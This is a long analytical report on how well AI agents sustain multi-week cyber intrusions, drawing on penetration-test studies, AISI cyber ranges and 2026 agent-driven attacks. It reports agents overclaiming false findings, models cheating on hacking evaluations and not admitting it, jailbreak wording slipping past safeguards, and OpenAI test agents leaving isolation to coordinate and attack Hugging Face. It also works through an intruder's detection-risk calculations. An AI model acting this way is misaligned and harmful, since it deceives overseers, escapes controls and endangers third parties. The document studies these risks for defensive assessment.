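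The researchers also built an agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model starts helper agents and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version ran on GPT-5, and the other ran on a mixture of models with Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers. Both worked for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten. They also tried several existing agent systems, but two refused the task and another got stuck in reconnaissance.

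| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Rank among the 15 that scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 71 | 97% | 1st to 13th |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 7th |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 11th |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 14th |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 15th |

Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. Lin and colleagues count duplicates as invalid, and the professionals submitted one duplicate between them, as did ARTEMIS. Excluding duplicates, the professionals submitted one wrong finding and ARTEMIS submitted six.

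Three of those six false findings were claims to have gained access. ARTEMIS reported a default password on a remote-control device, entry to a database and reused credentials that opened several systems. It rated two of these critical and one high. The other three were about web application pages that it flagged as dangerously exposed. In this small sample, ARTEMIS gave its most serious ratings to the false findings that an intruder would most want to believe.

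Lin and colleagues describe one such error. ARTEMIS tried default passwords on a login page and received the code "200 OK", which means only that the web server delivered a page successfully. The login had failed, and the server had sent the login page again. A person looking at the screen would have seen that at once, but ARTEMIS worked through text commands and took the code as proof that it had logged in.

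These percentages are rough. With 11 findings, 82 per cent being valid is compatible with a true rate between about 48 and 98 per cent. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The ranking makes the agents look better than they are, because Lin and colleagues' score adds points for valid findings and deducts nothing for false ones.

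*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) argues that agents chosen for their scores on simple, single-goal tests may "fail silently" on realistic targets, and proposes judging them by their findings. *ATOBench* (2026) tests how penetration-testing agents verify vulnerabilities when the target's evidence is misleading, as happened by accident to ARTEMIS on the login page.

### Exploits and bug reports that don't work

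False findings have also become a burden for defenders. On 21 October 2026, the PHP Foundation announced fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Hundreds of exploits that didn't work then appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one, according to Help Net Security, which cites Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In that report, Google's analysts complain of a flood of model-written exploits that their creators claim will work.

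Even organisations that only wanted to know whether they were safe found it difficult to check. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that version numbers were unreliable and that external scans produced both false positives and false negatives. About three weeks after the fix, attackers had made millions of attempts, but investigators had confirmed only a handful of break-ins. The experts ITPro interviewed attributed this mainly to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws in practice, so the low number of confirmed break-ins doesn't show how many exploits were fake.

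Companies that invite outsiders to report flaws have a similar problem. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) called poor model-written reports "the bane of vulnerability disclosure programs", though it gave no figures. In both cases, the person who submits a false claim loses almost nothing, and somebody else has to check it. An intruder suffers the consequences of their own agent's false findings, so they have much more reason to filter them out. Both cases therefore show how easily models produce false findings, but probably overstate how many a careful attacker would act on.

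### Why agents invent findings

A language model writes text that fits the text before it, and a report on a break-in normally contains findings. This process does not check the report against the target. The agent has to do that by reading its tools' output, which is often ambiguous, as it was on the login page.

Splitting the work among helper agents can make the problem worse. In one ARTEMIS log, a helper that had only scanned certain machines to list their services headed its report "MISSION STATUS: SUCCESSFUL" and listed "critical findings" for immediate exploitation. A supervising model that reads only such summaries, not the evidence behind them, could easily mistake a possible way in for an actual one.

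Scoring may also reward overclaiming. Under Lin and colleagues' formula, a critical vulnerability might earn 14 points, and a false claim loses none. Submitting a claim with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore adds 1.4 points on average, so an agent maximizing its score would submit it. If each false claim lost 5 points, submitting would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 5 / (5 + 14), or about 26 per cent. The models were not trained on this score, but training that rewards success without penalizing false claims would teach a model to overclaim.

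Models can also fail to notice when an attack has worked. Hackaday describes an experiment by Romy Haik of the security company ULTRARED, in which one model ran the attack, others chose and wrote the commands, and another judged the results. The system produced many false positives, but its bigger problem was that it often broke in without realizing it. It found 5 real flaws on deliberately vulnerable machines, while ULTRARED's ordinary scanner found nearly 100. ULTRARED has an interest in the result because it sells the scanner, and the gap has probably narrowed since the experiment in 2025. An unnoticed success wastes an intruder's effort but doesn't leave it with a false finding to build on.

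### What one false finding does to a plan

Suppose that on day 10 at Northmoor the agent tries the engineer's password on the gateway to the pump network, misreads the page it returns, and writes down that the gateway is open. It stops looking for other routes and spends the next ten days studying pumps. On day 12 the harness compacts the history into a summary that keeps this claim but drops the page it was based on, so nothing in the notes now marks the claim as a guess. The agent also lets its access to a second workstation lapse because it no longer seems necessary. When it tries the gateway again on day 20 and finds it closed, it has lost ten days and no longer has access to its only alternative.

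Plans usually depend on several findings. For the better version of ARTEMIS, 82 per cent of findings were true, so a plan that relies on five findings would have all five right only 37 per cent of the time. The chance is about 10 per cent for the GPT-5 version, which had 7 true findings out of 11, counting the duplicate, and 93 per cent for the professionals, who had 70 out of 71. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never checks a finding along the way.

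### Which claims are cheap to check

Checking can repair most of this damage, but how much effort it takes depends on the claim. At Northmoor, the agent might make any of the claims below.

| Claim | How to check it | Time | Risk to the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| This password opens the file server | Log in with it | Seconds | A failed login that defenders may notice |
| This exploit works | Run it and see how the target responds | Minutes | A crash or an alert |
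| This document is secret | Search for public copies, or ask an expert | Minutes to hours | None inside the network |
| Staff never look at this alarm at night | Watch for weeks, or read old logs | Hours to weeks | Longer exposure |
| Stopping this pump would cut off the hospital | Ask a water engineer, or stop the pump | Unknown | Stopping the pump reveals the intrusion |

The password claim can be checked without relying on the agent's judgement, provided the agent reads the result correctly. Some kinds of hacking have this feedback built in. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems searched programs for flaws, and a flaw often made the program crash, which a Hackaday columnist remarks is hard to miss, even for an AI.

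An AI model's false interpretation of what it examines may fool experts. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, published an example of the company's Opus model finding a complex vulnerability in source code. According to The Stack, the security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix. An intruder trying to disrupt a water supply depends heavily on such interpretations and may have no expert to correct them.

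If a share p of an agent's findings is true, and a check catches a share v of the false ones without rejecting any true ones, the share that is true after the check is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − v)). For the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, p is 64 per cent. A check that catches nine in ten false findings would raise that to about 95 per cent, and the chance that all five findings in a plan are true would rise from 10 per cent to about 76 per cent.

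The check has to be able to detect the error, though. ARTEMIS already had a module for reproducing findings, but it failed to filter out six false ones. If the module repeated the failed login and received "200 OK" again, it would have confirmed the false finding. A callback from the target is stronger evidence, because the model can't produce one by misreading a page.

There is reason to doubt an agent's own account of how it reached a result. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described how models attempted forbidden shortcuts in hacking tests, such as attacking the test software to find the answer. GPT-5.4 attempted such shortcuts in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked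 the models afterwards, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The percentages count attempted shortcuts, not invented credentials or findings.

### Testing a false password is visible

An intruder can test a password by trying to log in with it, but each failed login may raise an alert. Suppose an agent collects 40 credentials at Northmoor and about 7 are false, the same rate as for findings from the better ARTEMIS version. If each failed login has a 5 per cent chance of triggering an investigation, testing all 40 credentials has about a 30 per cent chance of triggering one. A human team with one false credential in 40 would run a 5 per cent risk.

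If the agent tested only the credentials its plan needs, the rest of its notes would contain about the same proportion of errors as before. GTG-1002's framework tested credentials systematically, which fits a group that attacked many organisations at once and could accept losing some of them.

Invented credentials may also be more revealing than mistyped ones. People often mistype their own passwords, but staff have little reason to log in to an account that has never existed. The Stack reports that in October 2025 the security company Volexity counted "nonsensical decisions" among its reasons for believing that one hacking group used language models. But a strange login helps defenders only if someone is looking for it, and the Bangladesh Bank hackers made one without being stopped.

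## How far do AI agents get in simulated networks?

At Northmoor a wrong password might start an investigation, but most cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks) let an agent fail any number of times. They are good tests of whether an agent has the technical skill to get through a network, but not of whether it could do so unnoticed.

RangeBench and AgentCyberRange stop each run after one or two hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets agents work for much longer, so its ranges are more relevant to a multi-week campaign. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building ranges because the capture-the-flag challenges it had relied on, short puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders do. AISI's ranges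 have since become far more complex, but nobody responds to attacks in the three with the most detailed public results (The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy).

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. McFadyen and colleagues describe the agent's goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. On the way, the agent steals credentials, moves between machines and takes programs apart to learn how they work. It starts with access to the network, so the simulation leaves out the stage at which Northmoor's attacker waited three weeks for a billing clerk to open a message.

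Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

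If the attack is a chain of 32 equally difficult steps, the success rate per step is the 32nd root of the completion rate. A step counts as a success even if the agent made an error, as long as it noticed and repaired it.

| Model | Runs finished | Plausible range for the true rate (95%) | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 96.3% |
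| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 96.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 98.4% |

Mythos Preview doubled its completion rate from 3 runs in 10 to 6 in 10, which required cutting its failure rate per step from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent. With only ten runs per version, the difference could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and 9 of their 20 runs succeeded, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead about 18 per cent of the time. A real improvement is still more likely, because the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range the earlier one had failed to finish.

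The steps are probably not equally difficult. The April version averaged 22 steps, but it would have averaged about 18 with a 96.3 per cent success rate at every step. Three of its runs completed all 32 steps, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18, whereas a constant success rate would have stopped them after about 12. They may have failed later than that because the later steps are harder, because the runs used up their budgets, or because the agent became less reliable as it went on.

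AISI cautions that a stalled run could mean either that the agent lacks the hacking skill for one step or that it can't sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters), reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. An agent that was losing track of its work would probably slow down gradually and stop in different places on different runs, so a sharp stop looks more like one obstacle that the model couldn't get past. But GLM-5.2's progress curve is an average over ten runs, which can hide differences between them, and AISI would have to start a fresh agent at step 11 to tell which explanation is right.

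The Northmoor campaign involves 60 hours of active work, three times the estimate for The Last Ones. If each 20-hour stretch were as hard as that range, the newer Mythos Preview would complete all three stretches 22 per cent of the time, and the April version about 3 per cent.

### What a larger budget buys

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more tokens. AISI also found that newer models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart of steps against tokens, where older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest ones climb steeply after the first million tokens.

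This is evidence of coherence, which is encouraging for an attacker. An agent that had lost track of its task after 20 million tokens would gain little from the next 80 million, and the older models seem to have behaved that way. But the chart counts completed steps, and that count can't fall, so a run that went in circles for 50 million tokens and then happened to find the next step would appear as progress. The chart's token scale is also logarithmic, so the same distance that represents 9 million extra tokens early on represents 90 million later.

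Money is hardly an obstacle. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The professionals in the university penetration test earned $2,000 for at least ten hours, so 20 hours of their time would cost up to $4,000. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but that model did worse than the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated runs would help little if it got stuck at the same step every time.

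### Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the type of equipment that runs power stations and waterworks. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI noted that this was weak evidence about the model's ability to hack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the part the range was meant to test.

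The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May, the first time any model had done so. That rate is plenty for an attacker who can practise on copies, but one who gets a single afternoon, as the attackers in Ukraine did in 2015, would have a 70% chance of failing.

The range also doesn't expose an agent to the risk of being discovered after an accidental shutdown, as the attackers at Petro Rabigh were. AISI's early ranges don't penalise an agent for actions that would set off alerts, so an agent could have finished Cooling Tower in a way that engineers at a real plant would have noticed. The completions are good evidence that a model can find a technical path to industrial equipment, but much weaker evidence that it could secretly keep control of that equipment until a chosen day.

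### Zero Energy

AISI planted weaknesses in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower for an attacker to find. It planted no route in Zero Energy, which it spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on cyber security, helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, relying on another outlet's summary, that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

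The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, it has three separately administered Windows environments, for office work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and machines run endpoint protection, which automatically detects and blocks malicious activity.

The models began on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login. They had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for the main administrator account in the research environment, and AISI gave them no hints. A submitted hash is either right or wrong, so a model couldn't pass by inventing a credential. ARTEMIS might have passed that way in a test that accepted its own report of a login.

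| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the typical time fell by a factor of 2.8 and the cost by a factor of 2.6 in about ten weeks. Several outlets led with the five-hour figure, including Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). That figure comes from the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median is a better guide to what to expect.

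AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year. The people who built the range were probably better placed than anyone to predict how long it would last, so their error is a reason to distrust confident predictions about which defences will hold.

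How the models worked matters as much for long campaigns as their score. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. An agent can't work like this if it forgets which hypotheses it has ruled out. GPT-6 Astra apparently kept it up for nearly two days in a typical run, without reminders of what it was doing. This is the best evidence from a simulated network that an agent can stay coherent for that long, though it rests on AISI's reading of the runs, not a measurement of coherence.

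GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If its history averaged 70,000 tokens, as assumed earlier for McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the run made about 1,000 model calls, or roughly one a minute. At that pace, Northmoor's 3,600 actions would take about three and a half such runs.

### What 12 successes in 12 runs can prove

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs could plausibly have a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. At that rate, it would succeed 12 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the same 5 per cent threshold gives a lowest plausible rate of about 76 per cent, or 66 per cent if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

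The gap between 78 and 99 per cent is large for an intruder who needs several successes in a row. An agent with a 78 per cent success rate would get through five equally difficult networks 29 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for an agent with a 99 per cent success rate. AISI would need about 300 runs without a failure to establish a rate of 99 per cent. At $168 each, those runs would cost around $50,000, and the result would apply only to Zero Energy.

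The more serious limit on what the results show about other networks is that all 12 runs attacked the same one. Suppose a model can always break into some hardened networks and never into others, and AISI happened to build one it can break into. By the same 5 per cent rule, the share it can break into could be as low as 5 per cent. Twelve runs on one network are therefore much weaker evidence about other networks than one run on each of 12 networks would be.

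Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, got less uniform results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a benchmark in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, adapting its plan and recovering from failures along the way. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39 per cent of the time at the "Hard" level and solved none at the "Elite" level. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with AISI's finding, but GPT-6 Astra, which never failed on Zero Energy, failed often on Irregular's tests.

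GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on every attempt also doesn't establish that its true success rate is close to zero. If it also had 12 attempts, a true success rate as high as 22 per cent would still produce no successes about 5 per cent of the time.

### The conditions of the test

AISI lists many conditions that separate Zero Energy from a real company, and they don't all favour the models.

| Condition | Likely effect on the models' chances, compared with attacking a real company |
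|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier |
| Endpoint protection ran, but no security team watched or responded | Easier |
| A router mistake let the models reach internal servers from the start | Easier |
| Some Windows protections for stored credentials were off | Easier |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network |
| The goal was a single password hash | Easier than a goal that needs judgement |
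| The network was small and had no cloud services | Unclear |
| The network had no real users or neglected old systems | Harder, with nobody to deceive and fewer leftovers to exploit |
| The internet was off | Harder |
| No human guided the models | Harder |

The router mistake is the most awkward of these because it let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected servers without first breaking into internet-facing machines. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. In effect, the models started with a foothold, though a worse one than Northmoor's attacker had, because the billing clerk's laptop came with a working account.

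The mistake therefore weakens the claim that a model can break into a hardened network from outside much more than the claim that it can spread through one. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start after initial access, so none of the three ranges tested the whole route from outside to the goal. The router mistake was realistic in that AISI's review missed it, and real companies' reviews presumably miss mistakes too.

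The safeguards are currently an obstacle for criminals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of its test attempts to trick a model into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 in 12 of these attempts still gets through, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it until the company notices. OpenAI said it had tightened the restrictions further for the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that users need separate verification to use the cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

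The simulated network has no cloud services, whereas most organisations now use an outside provider to manage logins, so techniques that worked on Zero Energy's own servers might not transfer. But real networks also have more machines, accounts and forgotten equipment, which could make them easier to attack because an intruder needs only one weak point. NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

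AISI describes the results as a minimum, because a better harness, a larger budget or human help could improve them. That is a reasonable claim about what the models could do to Zero Energy, but it doesn't make the results a minimum for real networks, where the first six conditions in the table would mostly be missing.

### How officials read the result

AISI says the findings support the view that both Astra models have reached the level OpenAI calls "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Zero Energy closely matches that wording, apart from the foothold. The definition doesn't mention avoiding detection or how long an attack must last, so a model can be Critical without being able to run a campaign like the one against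 Bangladesh Bank.

Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, took the result seriously but did not treat it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices NCSC commonly sees. According to Diario TI, Haigh also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but says this helps only if they react in time. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

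That judgement seems about right. It depends less on the 12 successful runs than on NCSC's knowledge of ordinary British networks, many of which are easier targets than Zero Energy. Even if the true success rate were well below 78 per cent, a model used against hundreds of these networks would get into some of them.

Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, because AISI has found them four to six months behind the leading models. If that happens, the condition about safeguards will matter much less, since anyone who holds a model's parameters can remove its refusals. His date could be too early. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months using GLM-5.2, with a longer lag on the ranges than on short tasks, and warned that open-weight models might not repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

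### Hours of work and weeks of presence

By late 2026, AISI's ranges could measure whether an agent keeps up skilled technical work for hours or days. GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours is about 1 per cent of the 26 weeks in the Northmoor campaign. In a typical run, the oldest information the model had to remember was less than two days old. The Northmoor attacker has to return in June to notes from April, and Zero Energy requires nothing similar.

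A simulated company with no real users also changes very little. Nobody replaces a laptop, leaves for another job or resets a password because it has expired. An agent's notes are therefore less likely to go out of date, which helps because the agents in Huang and colleagues' tests did badly when they acted on outdated notes. The lack of activity also removes opportunities, such as the administrator's login that CISA's red team had to wait for at a federal agency.

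The lack of a security team probably matters most. Cyberbit (2026), which sells training for security teams, analysed more than 1,600 exercises and found that teams took a median of 62 minutes to detect a simulated attack and another 71 to begin responding, or roughly 2 hours and 13 minutes in total. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about seven times as long. Even with the slowest median detection time in Cyberbit's data, 169 minutes, a team would begin responding after four hours, more than an hour before the fastest run finished.

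The teams in Cyberbit's exercises knew that they were in an exercise, and starting to respond doesn't mean removing the intruder. Their response time also counts only from the agent's first noticeable action, which might come late in a careful run. Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days, nearly eight times as long as GPT-6 Astra needed. An agent as capable as either Astra model would have had ample time in most of the networks that Mandiant investigated, but perhaps no chance against a team as quick as Cyberbit's.

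In April AISI said it planned to build ranges with both hardened systems and real-time responders. Zero Energy has the hardened systems but not the responders. Its next version will strengthen the isolation between parts of the network, and some runs will start outside the network and others inside. Those changes should settle how much the router mistake helped, but until AISI adds responders, Zero Energy can't be used to measure their effect on a model that needs 15 hours.

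## What happened when AI agents ran real intrusions for days or weeks?

Outside the test ranges, attackers used agents against hundreds of real organisations during 2026. The cases investigators describe in most detail lasted between ten hours and a little over two weeks. Where attackers were in charge, the evidence supports agents working for several hours at a time without human instruction. A longer stretch, of up to three days, occurred in an accident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

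### Two weeks at a telecom provider

In early November 2026, Malbear Labs, a small group that analyses malicious software, found an attacker's working folder open to anyone on the internet. It held more than 70 transcripts of an agent's sessions and reports the agent had written. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecom provider and 13 organisations that used the provider's data centre and cloud services. Malbear called the campaign Operation Snowball.

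The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a cheap Chinese model, in a harness the attacker built. The operator sent it brief messages, some of which only told it to continue or stop. Others set a range of addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits, or asked about items on the agent's list of weaknesses. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said the operator mainly checked progress and chose the next objective.

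The agent dealt by itself with failures it could see. When security software blocked one of its attacks, it changed its approach, and when the software blocked one of its tools, it wrote a replacement. It got in through a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in August, then used two more, catalogued in 2020 and 2013. Malbear lists over a dozen other flaws that the agent targeted, found or kept ready, and marks none of them as exploited. So the agent may have failed many times, but the provider apparently never removed it.

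The three forbidden machines would make a good test of coherence, because Salle and colleagues found that instructions about what to leave alone are among those that compaction loses most often. If the Snowball agent still avoided those machines in the last transcripts, either its harness was preserving the rule or the operator was repeating it.

The most alarming claims, including access to millions of patient records, come from the agent's own reports. They are somewhat suspect because the attacker's prompt presented the campaign as a game and the agent kept its own score, which gave it an incentive to count doubtful successes. It awarded itself up to 50 points for reaching a server and 2,000 for getting into a security platform, and it had 3,725 points when Pham found it.

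Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear's post leaves open whether anyone checked these claims with a victim, how much data left the network and whether the agent got into all 13 organisations. Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* (2026) adds that no third party has verified the scale. It also reports that on 10 November, two days after Malbear published, CISA added the entry flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are using. The listing does not confirm that this agent used the flaw.

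### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China, spread its agents across many more targets. On 17 October 2026 it began using ARTEX, an open-source framework in which a person sets a goal and agents plan and carry out the steps. Over the next 11 days, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, defence companies and telecom providers.

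A human operator remained in control, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. In transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered, the operator sent messages labelled "human instruction" at decision points, telling the agents, for example, to extract administrators' passwords or list the victim's security software.

It is unclear how many of the attacks succeeded. In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after entry at nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes targets where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. The success rate could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 70 per cent, and only the lower figure is based on confirmed cases.

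CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a person hacking by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CyberScoop also reports a rate of one request every ten seconds, which is only 360 an hour, so a request probably contained several commands or the higher figure came from several agents at once. At 1,500 commands an hour, the 3,600 actions of the Northmoor intrusion would take less than two and a half hours. This is a poor estimate of how long the intrusion would last, because much of the time is spent waiting for people, and many of ARTEX's commands are presumably scans.

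The agents also failed many times. Help Net Security reports that Storm-0940, another Chinese group using ARTEX, made more than 151,000 failed sign-ins to Microsoft accounts in one run, yet went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. If each failure had carried even a 1-in-218,000 chance of getting the group shut out, the group would have had at most an even chance of lasting through the run. So c, the chance that a failure ends the campaign in the earlier formula for repeated attempts, must have been close to zero in this case.

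### A few busy hours in a longer intrusion

*Kaspersky, eğitim kurumlarına yönelik yapay zeka ajanlı saldırıları ortaya çıkardı* (2026) describes attacks on educational institutions in Latin America and Africa in September and October 2026. The attackers broke in manually, stayed quiet for two weeks, and then installed a small program that carried out commands from an AI agent on the attackers' server.

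The program established persistence on the machine and examined it within two minutes, Help Net Security reports. The mapping took five hours. Some days later, the agent took less than an hour to spread to other computers, collect more passwords and export a database. These stages took about six hours in total, or 6 to 8 per cent of the three to four days between the installation and the attackers' control of the administrators' accounts. If the day of manual work and the quiet fortnight are included, the agent was active for 1 to 2 per cent of the intrusion.

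The attackers restarted their server mostly during business hours in China's time zone, which suggests that a person was looking after the operation during the working day. If so, some of the idle time may have fallen on nights and weekends. But Kaspersky cautions in its press release that the evidence doesn't show whether one operator controlled all the servers, so the restarts may not all belong to the same campaign.

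The Financial Times first reported the four-day intrusion of early July on 12 August, based on findings by Dream, an Israeli security company that had discovered an archive of 1,395 files online. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* describes up to eight agents that worked in parallel, mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream didn't name the victim, but a person with knowledge of the incident told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan.

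The agents ranked possible routes and changed the ranking as they learned more. If a technique failed, one agent had another search the internet for an alternative. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck, who says the agents worked in twelve waves and considers their methods ordinary. The weaknesses included passwords built from employees' ID numbers and a login check that someone had switched off.

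Later reports exaggerated the case. The agents went on to target Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, and TechRadar writes that the attack "hit" them. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, points out that Dream offers no evidence that the agents got into any of them. TechRadar also says eight AI models carried out the attack, but Dream found eight agents and couldn't identify the model behind them.

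*AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the shortest of these cases, from Unit 42, in which agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in under ten hours. Unit 42 says this work would once have taken weeks, which is plausible because CISA's red team needed about two weeks to take control of a Windows network. But an agent has hardly any time to lose track of its work in a ten-hour breach. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that agents in later cases used standard tools and left distinctive traces.

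### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. No human attacker chose the company as a target. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

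METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

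From OpenAI's point of view, this was a serious error because the agents left their assigned task and attacked an outside company. The incident is mixed evidence of coherence. Hundreds of agents pursued a common aim for a day or more, and a shared board can preserve what one agent has learned after that agent stops. But a false finding could also spread through the board, and the number of messages doesn't show how long any single agent kept to one plan. With 700 agents, most could have gone off course without stopping the attack.

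Besides the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta have reported unexpected attacks by new models during testing, according to Tom's Hardware. These incidents are especially relevant to misaligned AI because nobody had asked for an attack. They were short, and the companies running the tests could switch the agents off once they knew what was happening.

### Campaigns of a month or more

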